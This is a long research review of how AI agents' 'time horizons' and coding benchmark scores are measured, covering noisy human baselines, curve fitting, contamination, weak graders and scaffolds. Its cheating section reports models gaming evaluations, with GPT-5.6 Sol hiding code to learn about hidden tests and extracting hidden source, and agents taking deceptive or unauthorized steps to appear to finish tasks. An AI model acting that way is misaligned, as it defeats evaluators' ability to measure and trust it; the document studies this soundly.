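Thomas Kwa, first author of the time-horizon paper, thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the value of d. His model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons, has eight parameters instead of 33, and assumes no faster-than-exponential growth in capabilities. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and its median date for that share passing 99% is late 2032. The inputs are "basically educated guesses", so the model's agreement with other forecasts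 supports those forecasts only modestly.

### What would change their minds

METR's January note doesn't name a result that would overturn the trend, but it predicts a one-month horizon by 2030, and that prediction could turn out to be clearly wrong. More accurate measurements of how long people take on the long tasks could also change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether the more skilled human testers did the harder tasks.

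Cotra's March post sets no threshold either. Her argument would look much weaker if agents could consistently finish 80-hour tasks but still got stuck on larger projects made up of such tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calls for better human baselines and makes a testable forecast that agents will become more reliable than people at every task length sometime between September 2026 and April 2027, depending on how good the people are.

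Kokotajlo is the most explicit about what would change his forecast. He said he would expect powerful AI sooner if time horizons kept growing at the current pace or faster, or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He would expect it later if revenue only doubled. He also wanted regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, a measure he would rather extrapolate than time horizons. Finally, he wanted more evidence on whether agents' success rates fall as slowly as people's do when tasks get longer.

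He worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build and time. It might then be impossible to tell steady growth from a curve heading to infinity. METR did add longer tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

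## Whether human task time is a sound scale

METR's chart assumes that the recorded times are close to what skilled people need, and that difficulty for AI rises at a regular rate with the time a task takes people. During 2026, statisticians, bloggers and METR's own staff checked both assumptions. The recorded times were rough, especially for long tasks. The link between time and difficulty holds well across METR's whole suite but nearly disappears in one part of the range.

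### Who the timed people were

METR thinks its recorded times are probably longer than an expert would need in a normal job, because the people it timed were new to each task. They were also skilled but not exceptional, and METR wrote in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

Each task also had few human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number at about four, and only successful attempts count towards the recorded time. In a discussion of another reanalysis, a reply from METR's side put the number of usable times at "often 0-2" per task. Where METR had none, it used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that it did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66), compared with 12% of the 170 tasks in the first suite (21). The estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

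METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions measured the error in the human task times. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length. By the same calculation, averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6. METR also compared estimates made in advance with the times people later achieved, and 80% were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take five.

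Errors like these partly cancel out over 228 tasks, but not at the top of the range. A task can be among the longest in the suite because it really is long or because somebody overestimated it, so the longest recorded times are too long on average. This makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR tried two corrections:

- It cut every time above eight hours down to eight. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly inflated estimates are not responsible for the high figures.
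- It added extra random noise to the times, watched how the horizons changed, and projected the relationship backwards to a suite with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by roughly 25% to 40%.

The second correction is unreliable. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes tasks look shorter. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six. METR records two hours. But the second person's attempt is evidence that the task can take more than six hours, and if it counted as exactly six, the geometric mean would be about 3.5 hours. METR excluded failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. That justifies excluding some failures, but the times alone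 don't show which ones. Counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Using an ordinary mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would also make task times about 25% longer.

ErnestScribbler also finds that including random uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. An error shared by the whole group is more serious. If METR's group as a whole was faster or slower than the professionals it represents, by as much as people in the data typically differ from one another, every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, and more attempts by similar people would not reveal this.

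### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Even accurate measurements of human task time would be useless as a scale if human time had little to do with how difficult tasks are for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) considers the link too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful if the slope β of the fitted success curve is below 0.25 for more than half the models on a test. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. The average slope on METR's original suite was about 0.6, which multiplies them by about 1.8.

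Even on software tasks, the link between human task time and model success may not be strong. OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer test from paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should be a reasonable stand-in for the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR's January note mentions this as a limitation that it cannot explain. Prices may be a bad guide to hours, since clients also pay for urgency and set prices without knowing how long a job will take. The link may also be stronger in METR's suite than in paid software work.

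Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, made the most thorough check of METR's own suite. They took the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and applied item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. An exam board uses these methods to work out, from a table of right and wrong answers, how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. For an AI with ability α and a task with difficulty θ, the probability of success p satisfies

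log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

The difficulty θ describes how hard the task is for AI, whatever time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian then related it to the human time T:

θ = f(log₂ T) + family effect + task effect

The last two terms let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and let related tasks, such as a set of crosswords, be hard or easy together. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line, so each doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease.

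The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. This is why a model can go from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian give the example of two AIs with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes, which are almost two doublings apart even though the AIs have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

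A more flexible curve always fits old data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested whether theirs also predicted new results. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their curve had lower prediction error than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of these, the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

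The flat band mostly changes the earlier part of the chart. It matters more widely because it shows that the curve can bend, and nobody knows how the curve behaves above 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the straight line. The horizons of about a working week reported in November 2026 are beyond the range they could check.

They also plotted the ability scores α directly, without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to show ability on this suite well, though its units are somewhat misleading. It is more useful for comparing models than for learning what an "eight-hour" model can do.

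Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a scale like this to measure what it is supposed to measure. They tested only whether time predicts difficulty and whether equal steps in time mean equal steps in difficulty. They assume the other three: that the tasks represent real work, that a single ability number is enough, and that the human times are meaningful and well measured.

### How much depends on a few tasks

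Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent results by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR then looked for other choices that could matter as much, and found that failures on very easy tasks can raise a strong model's estimated horizon. When it replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula assumes near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a handful of careless failures makes the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, little data constrains the curve at that end.

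METR also tried several other curves. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. The curve that best predicted unseen results used the same slope for every model, which suggests that the data are too limited to estimate a separate slope for each one.

The choice of tasks affects the horizon estimates more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench optimization problems, which METR thinks the model was simply good at. METR considers this kind of luck in the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, and its published intervals are so wide because they include it.

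*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post on LessWrong, calls the intervals "egregious" and objects that the chart hides them. In a reply, LawrenceC, who works at METR, agreed that the intervals are large but argued that the differences between models are still generally significant. All the models attempt the same tasks, so a suite that is too easy inflates the estimates for all of them. One can therefore be fairly sure that one model is ahead of another without knowing either one's horizon to within a factor of two. But METR's January note says it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

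LawrenceC conceded the post's other complaint, that there were too few long tasks, and said Opus 4.6's real horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

Marcus and other sceptics want to know how long a task can be before an agent stops being dependable. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to work this out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. A longer task then fails more often just because it offers more chances to fail. Success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

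P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Rearranging this gives h × log₂(1/p) as the length of the longest task an agent can do with reliability p. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 16 × 0.322, or about 5 hours, the 90% horizon is about 2.4 hours, and the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

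The measured gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons is wider than Ord's model predicts. METR's first results for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, where Ord's model would have given 4 hours 40 minutes. Later versions of the result show that some of this disagreement comes from the fitting problems described above.

| Version of the Opus 4.6 result | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model |
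|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |
| After METR corrected its mistake | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |
| Corrected, and adjusted for noisy task times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 2 h 27 min |
| Adjusted for noise, same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 32 min |

The 50% horizon was about 14 times the 80% horizon before the corrections and about five times in the last row. Ord's model predicts a ratio of about three. The corrections bring the observed ratio much closer to that prediction, but the model still overestimates the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon.

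A likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose half of them have a failure rate ten times as high as the other half. Even if Ord's model is exactly right for each task, the average success rate drops quickly at first as tasks get longer, because the hard ones fail, and then more slowly. The 50% horizon is then about four times the 80% horizon instead of three.

Repeated runs support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, under METR's fitted curve with independent runs, an agent should get the same result on every run for about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from particular tasks it can't do rather than from random slips, and Ord's constant rate describes the average better than it describes any one task.

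The 80% figure is also disputed. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The first is the length at which an agent passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The second is the length at which it passes a randomly drawn task 80% of the time. Users need the second, which is shorter because some tasks are unusually hard. For one leading model of late 2025, Moss got about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

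Moss at first thought METR's figure was the first kind. METR's staff replied that their curve already includes every run on both easy and hard tasks, which brings it closer to the second, and Moss withdrew that part of the criticism. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the second definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If so, Moss's estimate of five minutes is much too low. But careful people using nearly the same data still got 80% horizons that differed by more than a factor of ten, so an 80% horizon deserves less trust than a 50% one.

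Estimates of the time horizon at 99% reliability depend almost entirely on which curve one assumes, because the data provide almost no information at that level. For the first published Opus 4.6 result, extending METR's S-shaped curve to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds, while Ord's model gives almost 13 minutes. The two models agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of nearly 90 at 99%.

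Measuring a 99% time horizon would require a much larger test. If an agent passes all of n different tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 tasks of similar length, which matches METR's estimate. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Running the same tasks again adds little information, since the results are usually the same. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have risen together. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the 99% horizon's growth rate.

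### Which errors change the growth rate

Most of these problems change the height of the curve, and only some change how fast it rises. Suppose a task of true length t has a recorded length of c × t^γ. If γ is 1, every horizon is off by the same factor c, and the doubling time is unaffected. If γ is above 1, the error grows with task length, and the true doubling time is γ times the measured one.

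Using newcomers instead of experts mostly affects c, and so does the choice between two kinds of average. These criticisms, like the dispute about 80% reliability, seriously weaken statements such as "this model can do a day's work" but barely affect the estimated growth rate. Even Moss's much lower horizons delay forecasts by only about a year, because they lower the whole curve.

Failed attempts could affect both, since people fail long tasks more often than short ones. ErnestScribbler's doubling times still changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including those that counted failures. The choice of success curve also seems to matter little here. One reader of *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that many different curves produce the same exponential trend.

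Errors concentrated in the long tasks matter more because they distort the growth rate. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, about 35 months, the horizon doubled 7.7 times, or once every 4.5 months. If the times for the longest tasks are too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 while those for tasks of a few minutes are right, the horizon doubled only 6.5 times, or once every 5.4 months. Growth would still be fast, but much of the apparent speed-up since 2023 would disappear. If METR's better baseliners did the harder tasks, which has not been tested, growth would look too slow instead. METR could check both possibilities by timing more people on long tasks, though those are also the most expensive to time.

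The flat band undermines the assumption that each doubling is an equal gain in ability, but it does not cast doubt on the level for current models or the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in their model and explicitly leave the exponential growth unchallenged. SWE-Lancer raises a separate doubt about whether the scale applies outside METR's suite.

Even perfect measurements of past performance would not settle the forecast. Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results, and all four matched about equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI would reach a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033. With a curve that bends upward, the range was July 2028 to March 2032. A fourth curve, which levels off, almost never reached that horizon.

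## Whether contamination, faulty grading and cheating inflate scores

A time horizon means little if the passes and failures used to calculate it are wrong. An agent can pass a task without the skill the task was meant to test if its training data contained the solution (contamination), its developer trained it on many similar tasks, the grader accepts bad work, or the agent cheats. These problems need separate checks because, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a new task can have weak tests, and models may have seen the solution to a well-tested task in training.

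Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each starts from a real problem reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to submit a patch (a set of changes to the code). It never sees the tests that decide the result. Some check that the patch solves the problem, and others that it hasn't broken anything else. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) called the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents, but limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

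Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of new model announcements, but OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

### Solutions in the training data

Companies train models on large amounts of public code, so a model may have read the official fix for a SWE-bench task. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for this by giving models only the text of a problem report and asking which file contained the bug, which a model would struggle to work out from the report alone. Accuracy reached 76%, compared with at most 53% for files from outside the benchmark, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). Models can evidently guess many file names, since a report often mentions the part of the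 program that failed, but guessing doesn't easily explain the gap.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 turns per task to get them to reveal details that its questions had not contained. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 could see the official fix and could have hinted at it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such hints.

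These results show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the effect by disguising the projects. Its software renames files, functions and classes, so that QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. It also rewords the problem report, reorders the code and rewrites the lines around the bug without changing what they do. The original tests still check the agent's patch.

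Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%. Chen and colleagues tested the model with the largest fall only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked solutions. Renaming had by far the largest effect of any single change.

Knowing a project well is different from having memorized the fix. A programmer who had used Django for years would also slow down if everything in it were renamed. On one renamed task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same patch. Strange names could also make code harder to work on even for a model that had never seen it. To try to rule this out, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 tasks. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have left it with about 14, and chance could easily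 hide a difference of five tasks. The study therefore shows that familiarity helps, but it doesn't separate memorized fixes from ordinary knowledge of the code.

Some newer models reproduce a lot of public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also occur in the public original. This overlap exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and on no tasks for eight other models. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made a similar comparison on its own tasks and found little overlap, including for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. It also notes that Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorization from Opus 4.7's main SWE-bench scores.

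### Training on the same kind of task

A company can also raise a score without leaked answers by training on tasks that resemble the test. *How to game the METR plot* explains how this could have worked with the 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's first suite. A public paper describes the pool these tasks came from, and most tasks in that range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy practice problems of both kinds from data vendors. The post doesn't accuse anyone of training for METR's chart, because companies have other reasons to want these skills. OpenAI had openly said it was targeting them in its coding models.

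A few extra passes from contamination, faulty grading or cheating could greatly lengthen a model's measured time horizon. One reader noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's time horizon, with an average score of 75% compared with GPT-5's 70%. In a suite of 170 equally weighted tasks, that five-point difference is eight or nine tasks.

The post's evidence that training choices affected the chart is weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of those between two and four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because of its dangers. One reader thought a different explanation was about as likely as not: the human examples in training data leave out more of the thinking behind long tasks than behind short ones.

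In the replies, METR staff defended the exponential trend, but a co-author of the original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons for caution. When a reader pointed to the six-year trend, another answered that the AI industry had changed so much in the last couple of years that the older data were of little use for predicting the future. The post's author conceded some of the statistical points but still thought that the match between METR's topics and the companies' priorities was a serious problem.

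Nobody in this exchange measured how much targeted training had raised scores. That would require comparing tasks on topics that companies train for with equally long tasks on topics they ignore. The gain may also be real. An agent that has practised cybersecurity contests is better at them, and METR cares about that skill for its own sake. But the score is misleading as evidence about work the agent wasn't trained for.

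### Graders that pass bad work and fail good work

SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote to check their own fix for the original problem, so a wrong patch can pass. In one task, Django has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

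Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such gaps systematically. They had a language model write patches that were subtly wrong but still passed, then generated new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (2025), found only 169 wrong patches among those that had passed, and its corrections lowered the top score from 55% to 53.6%.

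Part of the difference comes from how strict the new tests are. Wu and colleagues note that the first version of the SWE-ABS tests required quirks of the official fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and its creators had to revise or remove those tests. Wu and colleagues also review PatchDiff, a study in which 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the official fix on some input. Researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. Running all of the projects' existing tests, which is a less debatable check, caught 68 of the 877 patches, or about 8%.

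For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI patches and 47 human patches that had been accepted years earlier. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68 to allow for their strictness. The AI scores were still 24 points lower than under the automatic grader, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions.

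A human contributor could normally revise a patch after the first review, but each agent had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The gap between the grader and the maintainers seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, it grew by only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result may not hold for current agents.

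Tests can also be too strict, which lowers scores. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In others, the tests check for behavior that the instructions leave out. For example, one task describes a single bug in a function, but its tests also cover two other bugs in the same function.

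OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, and the leading score had already reached 80.9%.

Near such a ceiling, contamination can help a model pass strict tests, because a model that has seen the official fix can supply a name that the instructions omit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from a later version of Django. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the instructions left it out. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen during training.

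OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An agent that failed all of those would score at most about 70%, so the best agent must be passing some. Agents pass some broken tasks because the tests check too little, and others probably because they guessed or recalled details that the instructions left out.

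### Errors in other agent benchmarks

Similar faults are common in other benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main conditions are that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and that the grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second. Zhu and colleagues, who include the sceptic Sayash Kapoor, also estimated the size of several errors and helped repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

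| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for an attack command in a log, even if the command never ran | 32.5% too high |
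| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the test came out | 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. But some of these figures describe only what an agent could gain from a fault. Zhu and colleagues do not say, for example, that real agents reached 100% on SWE-Lancer by replacing the tests. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from work that AI systems actually produced, and they show that scores were too high on KernelBench and too low on OSWorld.

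### Agents that cheat

METR counts a run as cheating, or reward hacking, if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It normally marks such runs as failures.

This rule determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

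| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. Even at the fast pace of one doubling every 89 days, that is over a year of progress.

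Counting cheating as failure understates the agent's ability if it could have done the task honestly and cheated because it was quicker, while counting it as success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Leaving the runs out probably overstates the agent's ability, because it has more reason to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise complete. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

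METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

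Other models cheat too. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR described cheating in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorized steps to complete them or appear to complete them. METR can only fail runs in which it detects cheating, so undetected cheating still raises the time horizon. According to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats. Cheating is also a problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, regardless of its effect on the score.

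### Whether gains appear on better tests

Those who trust the trend reply that scores also rise on new, private and repaired tasks. The evidence mostly supports this for repaired tasks. The best agent still solved 65.4% of SWE-bench Verified under the stronger SWE-ABS tests. In METR's merge study, each new Claude model either passed more often or tended to fail for less serious reasons. Even SWE-bench Pro shows some real improvement. If agents had failed every broken task at the start and passed them all eight months later, that would explain only 30 of the 57 points gained. The other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. OpenAI also found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

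On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7.2 hours. If excluding the public tasks shortens the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 by only 5% to 10%, the horizon doubled roughly seven times between the two models. That is once every five months, compared with every four and a half months when public tasks are included. Leaked solutions to public tasks therefore can't explain most of the growth.

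The evidence from new tasks is more limited. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47% of SWE-bench Verified and 17% of the 110 tasks that postdate its release, but the newer tasks may be harder. Measuring a trend would require testing several generations of models, each on new tasks of similar difficulty.

In MirrorCode, a test from METR and Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without access to the source code. METR reports that agents can complete some tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. Copying a memorized program would not be enough because the language is different, but having seen the original could still help.

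None of these checks rules out targeted training. Even if a cybersecurity contest is new, private and carefully graded, a company that has trained its model on thousands of similar contests will still have an advantage.

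## Whether scaffolds, budgets and test conditions hide ability

Leaked answers and weak graders mostly raise scores, but test conditions can also lower them. An agent may fail because it ran out of budget, had poor tools or got only one attempt, even though the same model could do the task under better conditions. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, budgets and tuning to bring out what a model can do. Sceptics such as Marcus worry about the opposite, that the software around a model makes a weak agent look strong. An experimenter can measure either effect by changing one condition and keeping the model the same.

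### Scaffolds

METR runs most models in one of two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop, and Triframe compares several possible actions at each step. Programmers more often use Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR had underestimated the best agents since May 2025 by leaving these products out. A reader then pointed out that METR had already tested them, and the post now includes a correction.

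METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with the ReAct scaffold using Opus 4.5, and Codex with the Triframe scaffold using GPT-5, on the TH1.1 tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while they work, but nobody does in METR's tests. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed its own four-step plan and submitted the result despite identifying it as poor. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a variant that may suit Codex better, but the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

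Scaffolds seem to matter more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared public results for 20 models, each run in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 percentage points. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in the Claude Code scaffold and 76.4% in Meta-Harness.

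With METR's formula and its average slope of 0.6, a rise from 43% to 57% on tasks of a given length nearly doubles the time horizon. But that gap is between the worst scaffold and the best, so most choices of scaffold would lower the time horizon by less. The results also differ in prompts, versions and budgets, and some developers may have tuned their scaffolds to this test.

The choice of scaffold changed older models' scores on SWE-bench Verified a lot, but it makes little difference for recent models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, 77.6% in a much more elaborate one and 80.9% in Anthropic's own. Switching to a better model in the same scaffold raises scores more than this. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, the Terminal-Bench score rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 64.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

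So elaborate scaffolds explain little of the recent progress in software. Marcus's point about tools is harder to dismiss, because even the simplest of these scaffolds lets the model run code and read the result. Tools matter a great deal on WebArena, where agents use websites. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 13.1% there without a scaffold and 54.6% with the best one.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

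Testers usually limit how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, an agent can use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI while keeping the scaffold the same. When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was right.

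| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

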